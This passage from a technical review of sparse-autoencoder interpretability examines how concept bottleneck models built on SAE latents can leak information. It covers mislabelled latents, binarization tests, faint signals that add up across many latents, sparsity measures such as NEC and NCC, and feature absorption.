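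Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, point out that a label can pass a common test without predicting how strongly its latent fires. The test asks a language model to predict from the label whether the latent fires on a given text. Across hundreds of language-model SAEs, the latents that contributed the largest share of the total activation were also systematically less interpretable than the rest, so the paper warns against assuming that strong latents are well labelled. A latent may fit its label best when it fires strongly for that latent, and still fit worse than a latent that contributes little.

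In DN-CBM, Rao and colleagues' model, each latent's label comes from its dictionary vector, not from examples that activate it weakly or strongly. The activation's magnitude comes from the encoder weights, which may point in a different direction from the dictionary vector. Zhang and Wang describe the dictionary vector as specifying what a latent represents and the activation as measuring how much of it the input uses. A label based on the dictionary vector does not directly describe what determines the activation.

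### Hard concept bottlenecks

Researchers had already tried removing magnitudes from ordinary CBMs. A soft CBM passes graded concept scores to the head, while a hard CBM passes only yes-or-no values. Havasi and colleagues trained the hard head on the true concept values. For a new image, their model predicts a probability for each concept, draws 200 yes-or-no lists from these probabilities, and averages the head's outputs. The probabilities still affect the result, but only as uncertainty about which concepts are true. Because the head is trained only on yes-or-no values, it cannot learn to use a pattern such as 0.95 for fur and 0.90 for tail to identify cats.

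They compared the designs on the bird photographs, with 112 concepts. Concept accuracy here counts a photograph as correct only if all 112 concepts are right.

| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent training | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, sequential training | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Soft, joint training, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint training, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
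| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, with each concept predicted from the earlier ones | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The joint model with λ = 0.01 almost never predicted every concept correctly, yet it predicted the right species in 82.1% of cases, so its scores must have encoded the species in some other way. The hard model was about three points less accurate on species than the best soft one, and modeling correlations between concepts recovered most of that difference. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of binarization, because the hard models had a two-layer head and the soft ones had a linear head.

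Binarizing lowers accuracy much more when the concepts carry little information about the class. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) used pictures of objects in which the class was the object's shape and the concepts covered other properties. An ordinary CBM identified the shape in 99.9% of cases, while two models whose heads received only yes-or-no concepts identified it in 24.2%. On birds, with part of the attribute list withheld, the difference was far smaller, with 77.6% accuracy for the ordinary CBM and 75.5% and 73.5% for the other two.

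The same experiments show that the rounding used with a hard head keeps extra information from the head but leaves it in the scores themselves. Almudévar and colleagues measured how much the scores reduced uncertainty about a property that was relevant to the class but missing from the concept list. In the object pictures, the reduction was 28.1% for the ordinary CBM and 28.2% for one of the two hard variants.

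An SAE bottleneck can binarize its latents, but it has no true concept values on which to train the classifier head. The head has to learn from the latents' firing patterns instead. If a latent labelled "striped" also fires on most pictures of fences, a head trained on firing patterns can learn to use it to recognize fences, while a head trained on true concept values would never learn that association.

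### Binarizing the latents of a language model

The main test of binarizing SAE latents comes from text classification. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) used three models with two or nine billion parameters from Gemma 2, a family of open language models from Google. They took SAEs for an early, a middle and a late layer from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained on these models. The SAEs had between about 16,000 and 131,000 latents, and they chose the ones in which the number of latents firing on each token (a word or part of a word) was closest to 100.

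A classifier needs one list of numbers for a whole text, so they added up each latent's activations over all n tokens:

F = f₁ + f₂ + … + f_n

They then either kept these sums or binarized them, setting each latent to 1 if its sum exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise. They trained only a logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities. They evaluated it by five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the data, tests on the remaining fifth, and repeats until every fifth has been the test set. The tasks included detecting harmful prompts and attempts to get around a model's restrictions, and sorting bank customers' questions into 77 types.

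SAE features reached a macro F1 (the average F1 score across classes) above 0.8. With all latents included, the binarized features outperformed both a classifier based on weighted word counts and a linear probe on the last token's activation. Gallifant and colleagues conclude that binarizing maintains or improves performance, and they made it their default. The size of the difference is hard to judge because the article shows the mean scores with and without binarization in a chart, on an axis from about 0.75 to 0.95, without stating the values.

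Binarization did less well in a variant that kept only the 20 or 50 strongest activations on each token and set the others to zero before summing. It could lower the score, and the version with 50 activations and real-valued sums sometimes slightly outperformed the binarized full set. This may be because the selection has already discarded the weak activations, so binarizing removes little noise and loses useful detail. Wider SAEs gave lower scores in every configuration, and the decline was steepest without binarization, which again suggests that many of the small values hindered the classifier.

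The paper does report scores for another comparison, on detecting toxic text in several languages. The binarized features scored between 0.85 and 0.90, and the probe on the model's activations scored between 0.80 and 0.85. This is weak evidence about magnitudes, because the probe received only the last token's activation, while the SAE features drew on the whole text.

Summing activations across tokens also makes a 1 harder to interpret. A latent that fires once at 0.9 gets a 0, while one that fires at 0.02 on each of 60 tokens sums to 1.2 and gets a 1. The threshold therefore tests a mixture of how often and how strongly a latent fired, and binarizing removes both. Summing also makes the features less sparse than they appear. With about 100 latents firing per token, a 200-token text contains about 20,000 firings, so a large part of a 16,384-latent SAE could be active somewhere in it.

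### What a surviving score shows

If accuracy holds up after binarization, the classifier didn't need the magnitudes for that task. The firing pattern may still contain far more information than the labels express. In an exploratory test, Gallifant and colleagues gave pictures to a vision-language model and passed its activations through an SAE trained on text. A latent labelled as relating to cloud computing and infrastructure fired on 89 of 100 pictures of clouds. A binarized classifier could use that latent to recognize clouds, but an explanation based on the latent's label would attribute the prediction to cloud computing.

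If the score holds up after binarizing the features and retraining the head, that also doesn't show that the original head ignored magnitudes. The retrained head may rely on different latents. There are thousands of them, and whether several others fire may provide the same information as one latent's strength. Retraining tests whether the firing pattern is sufficient. Finding out what the original head relied on requires keeping that head and changing its input.

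Reusing the original head on binarized activations can cause errors because binarization changes their scale. Suppose a latent fires at 5 on every image of one class and never on the other, and the head has a weight of 1 and a bias of −2.5. The head separates the classes perfectly. After binarization the scores are −1.5 and −2.5, both negative, so accuracy drops to 50% even though the firing pattern still identifies the class without error. Replacing each non-zero activation with the latent's average value when it fires, instead of with 1, avoids this. In the zebra example that average is 0.65, which gives every image a score of zero, so the head correctly fails to separate the classes. Shuffling a latent's magnitudes among the images on which it fires serves a similar purpose and also preserves their spread.

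The threshold determines which differences in activation strength binarizing removes, so it can also undo the test. At 0.65, a retrained head again separates zebras from tigers perfectly. Choosing the threshold for the best classification accuracy will tend to lead to such values. It would be safer to set it at the activation where the label becomes true of the image, without reference to the classes, and to report results for a range of thresholds. A threshold of zero is not neutral either, because it treats weak activations, which often fit their labels worst, the same as strong ones.

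Binarizing at a threshold above zero both removes weak activations and erases the differences among strong ones. Gallifant and colleagues describe binarization as a form of feature selection, so some of its benefit may come from removing the weak activations. A third classifier that sets activations below the threshold to zero and leaves the rest as real numbers would separate the two effects. If it did as well as the binarized one, the remaining magnitudes would add nothing.

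Near-duplicate latents also limit how much magnitude information binarizing removes. Suppose a second "striped" latent has the same encoder weights as the first but an offset that is lower by 0.5, so that it fires at 0.4 on zebras and not at all on tigers. After binarization with a threshold of zero, the two latents are 1 and 1 for zebras and 1 and 0 for tigers, which preserves the difference that binarization was supposed to remove. Ten such latents with staggered offsets could distinguish eleven levels of magnitude. Zhang and Wang found distinct latents with nearly identical dictionary vectors in language-model SAEs. This doesn't establish whether their encoders are staggered in this way, but a naming method based on dictionary vectors would tend to give them the same word.

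### The missing test on images

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have compared binarized and real-valued latents in an SAE bottleneck built for images. The closest work is a preliminary experiment by Gallifant and colleagues with PaliGemma 2, a vision-language model based on Gemma. They ran its activations through Gemma SAEs to classify images of everyday objects, Indian dishes and 102 kinds of flowers. Binarizing the full set of latents gave the best performance overall. This result may not carry over to a bottleneck such as DN-CBM, because the SAEs were trained only on text and the model received some text with each image.

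Skirzyński and colleagues found a clear loss of accuracy when they rounded the scores of CBMs that had no SAE. But a bottleneck with 8,192 latents has many more ways to identify a class from which latents fire, so it might lose very little accuracy. Testing this would take little compute, since Rao and colleagues compute all the latents' activations once, before they train the head. One would only have to replace the stored values with zeros and ones and retrain the head.

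### Codes that are binary from the start

If an SAE is binarized only after training, it may already have learned to store information in activation magnitudes. Quirke and colleagues prevented this by binarizing during training. Their binary coders set the k largest activations on each token to 1 and the rest to 0, then reconstruct the output from these values. A step from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient for training, so they used the gradient of a smooth S-shaped curve instead.

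To score the latents, they had a language model write labels for 400 of them, using examples from the whole range of activation strengths. The model then used each label to predict which of 100 text passages activated the latent. The binary coders' average score across latents matched or beat that of the ordinary coders at every layer tested. This advantage disappeared when they weighted each latent by how often it fires, and on SmolLM2-135M the binary coders often scored worse.

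The reason was a group of latents that fire very often and have no clear meaning. In one layer, the most frequent binary latent fired on over half of all tokens, while no latent of the ordinary coder fired on more than a tenth. Quirke and colleagues suspect that information normally carried by weak activations had moved into these latents. If so, the leakage would have moved from the magnitudes to the firing pattern, and the leaked information would be no easier to name. The binary coders also reconstructed the network's activity less accurately, and Quirke and colleagues "cannot recommend" them for most purposes.

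Some of their other results are more favourable to the binary coder. On a larger model, SmolLM2-1.7B, it stayed ahead even after weighting by frequency, with an F1 of 0.80 against 0.66 in one labelling test and 0.70 against 0.67 in the other. Both scores come from a single training run. In a benchmark that trains small classifiers on SAE latents, fine-tuned binary coders also beat fine-tuned ordinary ones at three of four layers, for instance by 67.8 to 60.4 at layer 9.

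A good score doesn't guarantee that a binary latent's label is accurate. One latent with a perfect score had a label about the verb "search" and its variants, but it didn't fire on several occurrences of those words. The scoring didn't detect this because it compared the latent's activating passages with random ones, which seldom mention searching.

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, also force every latent to 0 or 1, but they report no latents that fire on a large share of inputs. They add two penalties, computed over batches of 512 activations. One keeps down the entropy of the latents' average firing rates, and the other discourages latents from firing together. They also report more interpretable latents than any of the other methods they compared. Quirke and colleagues fixed only the number of latents that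 fire on each token, so the same latent could still fire on nearly every token, which may explain the difference. The two groups used different language models and different ways of scoring labels, so it remains unclear whether the penalties make the information easier to name or spread it over many rarer latents.

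## Many faint features together, and limits on how many a decision may use

A bottleneck can leak even if no single latent predicts the class well. A head on thousands of latents can give each a small weight and add up signals too weak to notice one at a time.

### How a head on the latents copies a linear probe

Recall that some linear head on the latents can imitate any linear probe, up to a constant and the SAE's reconstruction error. Keeping the error in the equation shows how much it can matter. If the probe scores a class as v · a, then

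v · a = (W_D v) · h + v · b + v · (a − â)

The first two terms are the copied head and the constant. The last term is the part of the probe's score that the head misses, and its size is at most ‖v‖ · ‖a − â‖.

Only differences between scores decide the class. If the probe prefers class k to class l by a margin M, the copied head prefers it too whenever

M > ‖v_k − v_l‖ · ‖a − â‖

This is the worst case, in which the reconstruction error points exactly along the direction that separates the two classes.

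The argument doesn't need the latents to be meaningful, and Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, prove a similar result for random concepts.

De Santis and colleagues measured how well such a copied head works. They trained SAEs on the final activations of three image classifiers and passed the reconstructions to each classifier's own last layer. That layer is linear, so this amounts to using the head W_D v. The head kept 98.4% of the original accuracy on bird species, 96.7% on ImageNet and 96.1% on skin lesions, with averages of about 8, 39 and 17 latents firing per image, respectively. A code can therefore be very sparse on each image yet preserve almost everything a linear classifier needs.

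Other SAEs preserve somewhat less. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation* (2024), Lim, Choi and colleagues replaced the output of a late layer of CLIP with an SAE's reconstruction. Without further training, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.3% to 64.8%. The rest of the network isn't linear, so the bound above doesn't apply directly, but the drop gives an idea of how much reconstruction error can reduce accuracy. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) reports results for linear probes trained on raw activations and on SAE latents. Every probe of either kind exceeded 90% accuracy for BLIP, another network trained on images and text, and most exceeded 85% for CLIP.

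The way Rao and colleagues chose the SAE for DN-CBM, by CLIP's accuracy on the reconstructions, favours SAEs whose errors don't disturb the classes. For the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, it led to the weakest of five sparsity penalties and the widest of three hidden layers. The table compares the resulting bottleneck with a linear probe, and does the same for ViT-B/16, a version of CLIP with a different image network (accuracy in %):

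| Dataset | Linear probe, ResNet-50 | DN-CBM, ResNet-50 | Linear probe, ViT-B/16 | DN-CBM, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 73.3 | 72.9 | 80.2 | 79.5 |
| Places365 | 53.4 | 53.5 | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.7 | 87.6 | 96.2 | 96.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.3 | 67.5 | 83.1 | 82.1 |

Rao and colleagues took most of the probe figures from CLIP's developers, so small differences in training may explain some of the gaps. Selecting a separate SAE for each dataset raised the ResNet-50 results a little further, for example from 67.5% to 69.2% on CIFAR-100.

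We would expect nearly equal accuracy from a head that is free to use all the latents, so it isn't evidence that the decision depends on the concepts the labels name. It doesn't prove leakage either, because a bottleneck with accurate labels and enough relevant concepts could reach the same accuracy, and training may find a head quite different from the copied one.

### How faint signals add up

Suppose there are two equally common classes and 400 latents, and each latent's values are normally distributed within each class, with a mean 0.1 standard deviations higher in the first class. A threshold halfway between the two means, applied to a single latent, classifies 52% of cases correctly, barely better than chance.

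Now add up all 400. The gap between the two averages grows 400-fold, to 40 standard deviations of a single latent. If the latents are independent within each class, the spread of the sum grows only by the square root of 400, to 20. The classes are now two standard deviations apart, and a threshold halfway between them is right in 84% of cases. In general, N latents with a gap of δ each give an accuracy of

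Φ(δ√N / 2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 1,600 latents, accuracy reaches 98%.

Real latents aren't independent, and correlation can slow this growth a lot. If every pair has a correlation of only 0.01 within each class, the sum of 400 latents is right in 67% of cases, and adding more never raises accuracy above 69%. These figures assume that every latent leans towards the same class. If half of them lean the other way, the head can subtract the sum of one half from the sum of the other, which cancels the shared fluctuations and returns accuracy to 84%.

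SAE latents also don't follow a normal distribution, since each is zero on most images. The same effect occurs with latents that are either on or off. Suppose 1,900 independent latents each fire on 5.5% of the images in one class and on 4.5% in the other. About 104 fire on a typical image of the first class and about 86 on a typical image of the second. A head that only counts the active latents is right in about 84% of cases. Binarizing the latents doesn't change this accuracy, because the head doesn't use their magnitudes.

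An explanation of such a decision would list around a hundred tiny contributions. If every label is true whenever its latent fires, a reader could in principle follow the decision by going through the whole list, but not by seeing only the top five. If the labels don't fit faint firings, even the full list doesn't help. Limiting how many latents the head uses addresses both problems, which is one reason researchers do it.

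Some latents seem to exist mainly to preserve general coordinates of the activation. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied dense latents in language models, meaning those that fire on a large share of tokens. Many form pairs with nearly opposite dictionary vectors. SAE latents can't be negative, so an SAE needs two of them to represent a coordinate that can take either sign. A classifier head can recover the signed coordinate by giving the two latents opposite weights. Other dense latents reconstruct principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Sun and colleagues found that dense latents often have a recognizable function, such as tracking a token's position in the text, so they reject the view that these latents are just training noise. But dense latents also give a classifier information that has little to do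 with a nameable concept in the input.

The information can also be present when no single latent represents it. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) applies an SAE to a network that processes neutrino detections. A linear probe on the full 256-number representation predicted the error in a neutrino's estimated direction with an AUC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the tests for capturing that property.

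Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences in which two people go somewhere and one gives the other an object. The right continuation is the recipient's name. Fifteen latents responded strongly to particular names. Together they explained 31% of the variance in the activations, while the full SAE explained 99.7%. When Munigety removed all fifteen, the network still preferred the right name on 98% of the prompts, so the latents that looked like the obvious explanation were not needed for most answers.

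Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that classifiers on language-model latents also improve as they use more latents. They tested 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly on Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they ranked the latents by the difference between their average activations on the two classes and trained a logistic regression on the top k. The classifiers also improved when the SAE allowed more latents to fire on each token. Even with the better settings, they did worse on average across the tasks than a logistic regression on the raw activations. Both kinds of classifier received only the last token, which makes this a fairer comparison than the one by Gallifant and colleagues, whose SAE features drew on the whole text. The worse results from SAE latents don't contradict the copying argument, because the largest of these classifiers used 128 latents out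 of at least 16,000.

The extra latents don't always help on new kinds of input. Kantamneni and colleagues trained a classifier to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, then tested it on sentences in other languages. Its eight latents included one for mentions of living rooms and another for objects and materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the latent whose description a language model judged most relevant raised the AUC by 0.024. The other seven apparently added signals that were useful on the training data but unreliable elsewhere.

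### Counting the concepts behind a decision

The simplest way to get a short explanation is to train the head without limiting how many concepts it uses, then show only the largest contributions. Srivastava and colleagues tested on the bird photographs whether such an explanation describes the decision. They deleted all but the five largest weights for each class from trained heads and compared the predictions before and after. In three CBMs without a limit, 49%, 81% and 98% of the predictions changed. In their own model, which they had trained to use about five concepts per class, 0.12% changed. None of the four models used an SAE, but the problem doesn't depend on how a bottleneck gets its concepts. Unless the head is sparse, a list of five concepts may leave out most of what produced the answer.

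Tools for exploring SAE features have a related gap. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents a tool that shows how each feature relates to a classifier's predictions and errors. Five PhD students who work on interpretability tried it. Most wanted to see all the features that activate on a given text, and one suggested looking for groups of features that activate together and predict the class. Examining features one at a time would miss the 1,900 latents in the example above.

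Srivastava and colleagues proposed a measure of sparsity for the head, the Number of Effective Concepts (NEC). With K classes, m latents and a weight w_kj from latent j to class k, it is

NEC = (1/K) Σ_k Σ_j 1[w_kj ≠ 0]

where the bracket counts 1 if the weight isn't zero and 0 otherwise. NEC is thus the average number of concepts with a say in a class's score. To reach a target, they begin with a penalty so strong that hardly any weights survive and relax it step by step until NEC is close to the target. They then delete the smallest weights to hit it exactly. They recommend comparing models at an NEC of 5, on the grounds that a person can easily inspect five concepts.

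De Santis and colleagues object that NEC also limits the total number of concepts available, most severely when there are few classes. With three classes, an NEC of 5 leaves at most 15 concepts for the whole task. A class with varied members may need more. ImageNet's pineapple class, for example, includes both peeled fruit and plants in a field. Recognizing either takes only a few concepts, but each requires different ones.

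Their alternative, the Number of Contributing Concepts (NCC), counts concepts separately for each image. Let u_kj = |w_kj h_j| be the absolute contribution of latent j to the score of class k on a given image. Sort these contributions from largest to smallest and count how many it takes to reach a share τ of their total. NCC is the average of this count over all N images and all K classes:

NCC_τ = (1/NK) Σ_i Σ_k min{ n : u₍₁₎ + … + u₍ₙ₎ ≥ τ Σ_j u_kj }

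where u₍₁₎ is the largest contribution to class k on image i, u₍₂₎ the second largest, and so on. De Santis and colleagues set τ to 0.95.

Suppose three latents contribute 4, 3 and 2 to a class's score, and ninety-one others contribute 0.1 each. If the head has no other weights for this class, the NEC is 94. The contributions total 18.1, and 95% of that is 17.195. The top three supply 9, and 82 of the small ones are needed to cover the remaining 8.195, so the NCC is 85. An explanation that shows only the top three would look convincing but account for about half of the total. If each small contribution were 0.005, the NEC would still be 94, but the NCC would fall to 3, because the top three would supply just over 95% of the total.

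For CBMs whose concept scores are never exactly zero, De Santis and colleagues prove that NCC at full coverage equals NEC. The assumption is reasonable for the scores in their own model, but not for SAE latents, most of which are zero on any given image. A latent that is zero contributes nothing, however large its weight. A head with nonzero weights on all 8,192 latents has an NEC of 8,192, but if only 39 latents fire on an average image, its NCC can't exceed 39. For SAE latents, a limit on NCC is therefore much looser than the same limit on NEC. Standardizing the latents first, so that each has an average of zero, would remove this difference, because latents that had been zero would take small negative values and every latent with a nonzero weight would contribute on every image.

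Rao and colleagues had used a similar count for DN-CBM, the average number of concepts needed to reach 0.9 of the original score. They found that decisions could be made highly sparse with a very small loss of accuracy. Their threshold is easier to reach than NCC's because it is a share of the net score, in which positive and negative contributions cancel. Suppose one latent contributes 9, fifty contribute 0.1 each, and another fifty contribute −0.1 each. The net score is 9, so a single latent reaches it. The absolute contributions total 19, and covering 95% of them takes 92 latents. If the fifty positive latents fire on one image and the fifty negative ones on another, the two scores differ by 10, which a count based on one image's net score can miss.

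### DN-CBM under a limit

De Santis and colleagues trained sparse heads for DN-CBM and compared their accuracy at an NCC of 5 with their average accuracy at NCC limits of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. The accuracy figures without a limit come from Rao and colleagues, who did not report any for birds.

| Images and backbone | No limit | NCC of 5 | Average over six limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 72.9% | 46.7% | 57.2% |
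| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 79.5% | 60.2% | 70.0% |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | | 38.2% | 49.0% |
| Birds, ViT-B/16 | | 48.1% | 66.2% |

On ImageNet, a limit of five concepts lowers accuracy by about 26 percentage points with ResNet-50 and 19 with ViT-B/16. Differences in how the two groups trained their heads may explain some of this drop, but probably not much, since accuracy also rises steeply as De Santis and colleagues relax their own limit. On birds with ViT-B/16, the averages in the table imply a mean accuracy of about 70% over the five looser limits, against 48% at the strictest one. So the latents contain the information needed to tell the birds apart, but the head needs more than five of them to extract it.

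The same pattern appears in skin-lesion classification, which has only seven classes. With ViT-B/16, accuracy was 43.9% at an NCC of 5 and 56.1% averaged over the six limits. A network trained on those images reached 79.4%.

### Why the accuracy falls

The drop may occur because the limit removes leakage. If much of the unlimited head's accuracy came from faint signals that the latents' labels don't describe, restricting it to a few latents would remove that accuracy. Srivastava and colleagues introduced NEC partly to remove such leakage, since bottlenecks with random concepts lose accuracy quickly as NEC falls.

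Another explanation, suggested by De Santis and colleagues, is that a small set of generic CLIP concepts may not be enough to predict a class. DN-CBM's SAE learned its latents from captioned web pictures, which seldom focus on the details that distinguish finch species. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that its concepts are relatively coarse and that they found no highly detailed ones, such as the body parts in the bird annotations. They also suggest that Places365 was their most favourable dataset because scenes contain many kinds of objects, which the SAE probably represents better than animal parts.

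The DN-CBM explanations in De Santis and colleagues' paper fit this account. For a picture of a bridegroom, the largest contributions come from "bridal" (6.42) and "couple" (2.05), and the 4,091 concepts outside the top five add 0.1 in total. For a great grey shrike, the top five concepts are "colors", "kramer", "field", "beige" and "flea", and the model predicts "scissor-tailed flycatcher" with 9% confidence. The dictionary has suitable concepts for an ordinary web picture of a wedding but seems to have none for a shrike.

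*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) tests this more systematically by comparing SAE latents for CLIP with the human annotations of the bird photographs. Single latents matched the attributes far less well than linear probes trained on the same activations, so the backbone contains information about the attributes that the SAE doesn't isolate in individual latents. Groups of latents matched better than single ones. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with fewer and broader categories, the matches were clearly better than on birds.

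Another possible reason for the drop is that an SAE may split one concept among several latents, so a limit on latents counts that concept more than once. Rao and colleagues show two latents labelled "tree", one for Christmas trees and one for trees in fields, and two labelled "bridges", one for arch bridges and one for suspension bridges. A head that needs four such latents to recognize every kind of bridge uses most of the latents it is allowed on a single concept. Merging latents with the same label before counting would remove this effect, but it would also hide any differences between them that the head uses.

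The evidence suggests that a poorly fitting dictionary is a large part of the explanation. An SAE trained on the task's own backbone kept nearly all of the accuracy with 8 to 39 latents firing per image. M-CBM, a model that De Santis and colleagues built from such SAEs, still reached 72.2% on ImageNet at an NCC of 5. However, M-CBM also differs from DN-CBM in its backbone and in how it obtains concept scores, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the dictionary. One could isolate it by keeping CLIP as the backbone, training a new SAE on images from the task, and limiting both heads to five concepts.

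However, a poor dictionary may well cause leakage. If no latent represents a shrike's black mask, a head without a limit can still identify the bird by combining hundreds of latents that respond to it slightly. These latents have labels like "beige" and "field", and none of the labels refers to the mask. The limit then removes accuracy that depended on leakage, which the missing concept caused. Whichever explanation accounts for more of the drop, no short list of labels explains the 72.9% accuracy.

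### Leakage that a limit leaves in place

A sparse head can leak through a single latent. In the zebra example, one latent labelled "striped" separates zebras from tigers perfectly by how strongly it fires. The head has one weight, so its NEC and NCC are both 1, the lowest possible values for a classifier that uses any concept. Limits on the number of concepts don't restrict how strongly each one fires, so a sparse head needs the binarization test as much as a dense one does.

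Limiting the number of features a decision may use also does not correct wrong labels. For a picture of a melanoma, De Santis and colleagues show a DN-CBM explanation with only two contributions, "magnesium" (0.05) and "ted" (0.03). The prediction is correct, but neither word describes anything in the picture. The model's confidence was 17%, barely above the 14% expected from an even guess among seven classes, so these latents gave the answer little support.

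Strict limits may even favour latents that track the class for reasons unrelated to their labels. Training in effect searches thousands of latents for the five that best predict the class. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compared SAEs using only the single latent that best distinguished examples of a concept from other inputs. SAEs with randomly initialized, frozen parts did about as well as fully trained ones. With tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with a concept by chance, so a good score from one latent is weak evidence that it represents the concept in its label.

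In the extreme case, one concept score stands for the class. The original version of VLG-CBM, by Srivastava and colleagues, annotates each concept only on images of the classes it belongs to. De Santis and colleagues point out that if a concept is marked as present only on images of one class, learning it is nearly the same as learning the class. In bird classification, this version came close to the accuracy of an unrestricted network at an NCC of about 1.5, even when its concepts were meaningless words. An SAE bottleneck has no such annotations, but a latent that fires on only one species would have the same effect under any label that didn't name the species.

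A count for each class also understates how many latents the classifier uses as a whole. With 1,000 classes and an NEC of 5, the head can use up to 5,000 latents. The model predicts the class with the highest score, so explaining why it chose one class over another requires the concepts behind both scores. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) limits the concepts further by arranging the classes in a tree and giving each branch point its own concepts, so that a prediction uses only the concepts along its path.

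The 5% of contributions that NCC ignores can decide a close case. Suppose class A gets 9.6 from its top five latents and 0.4 from many small ones, and class B gets 9.7 from its top five and nothing else. Five latents cover at least 95% of each score, so both classes satisfy the limit. Class A wins 10 to 9.7, but class B would win if only the top five counted. NEC avoids this problem because an NEC of 5 leaves no small weights beyond an average of five per class. Deleting the ignored contributions and counting how many predictions change, as Srivastava and colleagues did for larger models, would show how often this happens at a given NCC.

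## Labels that do not match what a latent responds to

Limiting a head to five latents per class makes an explanation short enough to read, but the labels must also be accurate. A label is a hypothesis that its latent fires on every input where the label is true and on no others. The label's precision is the share of the latent's firings where the label is true, and its recall is the share of inputs matching the label that make the latent fire.

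If a latent labelled "dog" fires only on terriers, the label is too broad, and the latent has perfect precision but low recall. If a latent labelled "terrier" fires on every dog, the label is too narrow, and the latent has perfect recall but low precision. A latent that responds to both dogs and snow, for example, may have no good one-word label. Another latent may fire on nearly every dog but never on pugs, which lowers its recall so little that a reader is unlikely to notice the exception from the score.

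In all these cases, whether the latent fires depends on something the label leaves out, and a head can use this information. A head could use the first "dog" latent to distinguish terriers from poodles, even after binarization, and the explanation would show the label "dog".

DN-CBM has two latents labelled "bridges", a label that is too broad to distinguish them. If a task had arch bridges and suspension bridges as separate classes, one latent could identify each class, and both explanations would read "bridges". Other labels in the model are arguably too narrow. The "column" latent fires strongly on pictures of a rocket and an elongated truck, and the "spheres" latent on snails and round-looking birds. Rao and colleagues consider these labels accurate because the objects share a shape, but someone who reads "column" in an explanation will probably think of a building. They do acknowledge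 an error when a latent labelled "plane" fires on a picture of an airport terminal, which they attribute to correlations that CLIP itself has learned.

### Splitting and absorption

The bridges are an example of feature splitting, in which a concept that has one latent in a small SAE has several in a larger one. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found feature splitting in SAEs for the language model Gemma 2, where one latent fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". They don't regard this as a serious problem, because both latents are easy to find. Splitting also does little harm in a bottleneck if the two latents have labels that reflect the difference between them.

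Their main finding is a less visible failure that they call feature absorption. It occurs when one concept implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with S". Let s and h be perpendicular directions of length 1 for "starts with S" and "short". On the word "short", the backbone's activation contains s + h. An SAE with a latent for each direction fires both at 1, which adds 2 to the sparsity penalty. If it instead has a latent with the dictionary vector (s + h)/√2, that latent can reconstruct the sum alone by firing at √2, which adds about 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, but the second has a lower penalty, so training favours it. The "starts with S" latent must then not fire on "short", or the reconstruction would contain s twice.

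Chanin and colleagues showed the effect on artificial data with four known features. When the features fired independently, the SAE learned one latent for each. When one feature fired only together with a more common one, the common feature's latent stopped firing on inputs that contained both. That latent's dictionary vector still matched the common feature perfectly, and only its encoder had changed. DN-CBM takes its labels from dictionary vectors, so it could give such a latent the right word even though the latent doesn't fire on some inputs that contain the feature.

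In one of the Gemma SAEs, a latent seems to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it does not fire on "short". A different latent fires on variants of that word. Its dictionary vector is only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of that direction. Switching it off affected the model's answer about the first letter far more than switching off any other latent. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" direction from this latent, the effect disappeared. They found this pattern, called absorption, in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the size or sparsity of the SAE didn't solve the problem.

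Because of absorption, a latent can reveal which word is present by not firing. Suppose a text contains one of 20 equally common words that start with S, and the "starts with S" latent fires on all of them except "short". Someone who knows only that the label is true has a 1 in 20 chance of guessing the word, but if they also learn that the latent did not fire, they know the word is "short". On average, knowing whether the latent fired adds 0.29 bits of information about the word beyond what the label gives, even though the latent's recall is 95%.

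An explanation also omits latents that do not fire, because a latent at zero contributes nothing to the score. Suppose a latent labelled "bird" fires at 1 on sparrows but not on penguins, and one labelled "feathers" fires at 1 on both. The head gives "bird" a weight of 3 for the class "sparrow" and "feathers" a weight of 2 for the class "penguin". A sparrow then scores 3 for "sparrow" and 2 for "penguin", while a penguin scores 0 and 2. The explanation for the penguin lists only "feathers", which is equally true of the sparrow. If "bird" fails to fire on penguins because of absorption, another latent fires on them instead. A reader who sees that latent in the explanation with the label "penguin" has lost no information. The missing activation leaks information if that latent has a poor label or no weight in the head.

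Chanin and colleagues studied only language models, but SAEs for images probably have the same problem. The mechanism requires only a sparsity penalty and one concept that implies another, as being a penguin implies being a bird.

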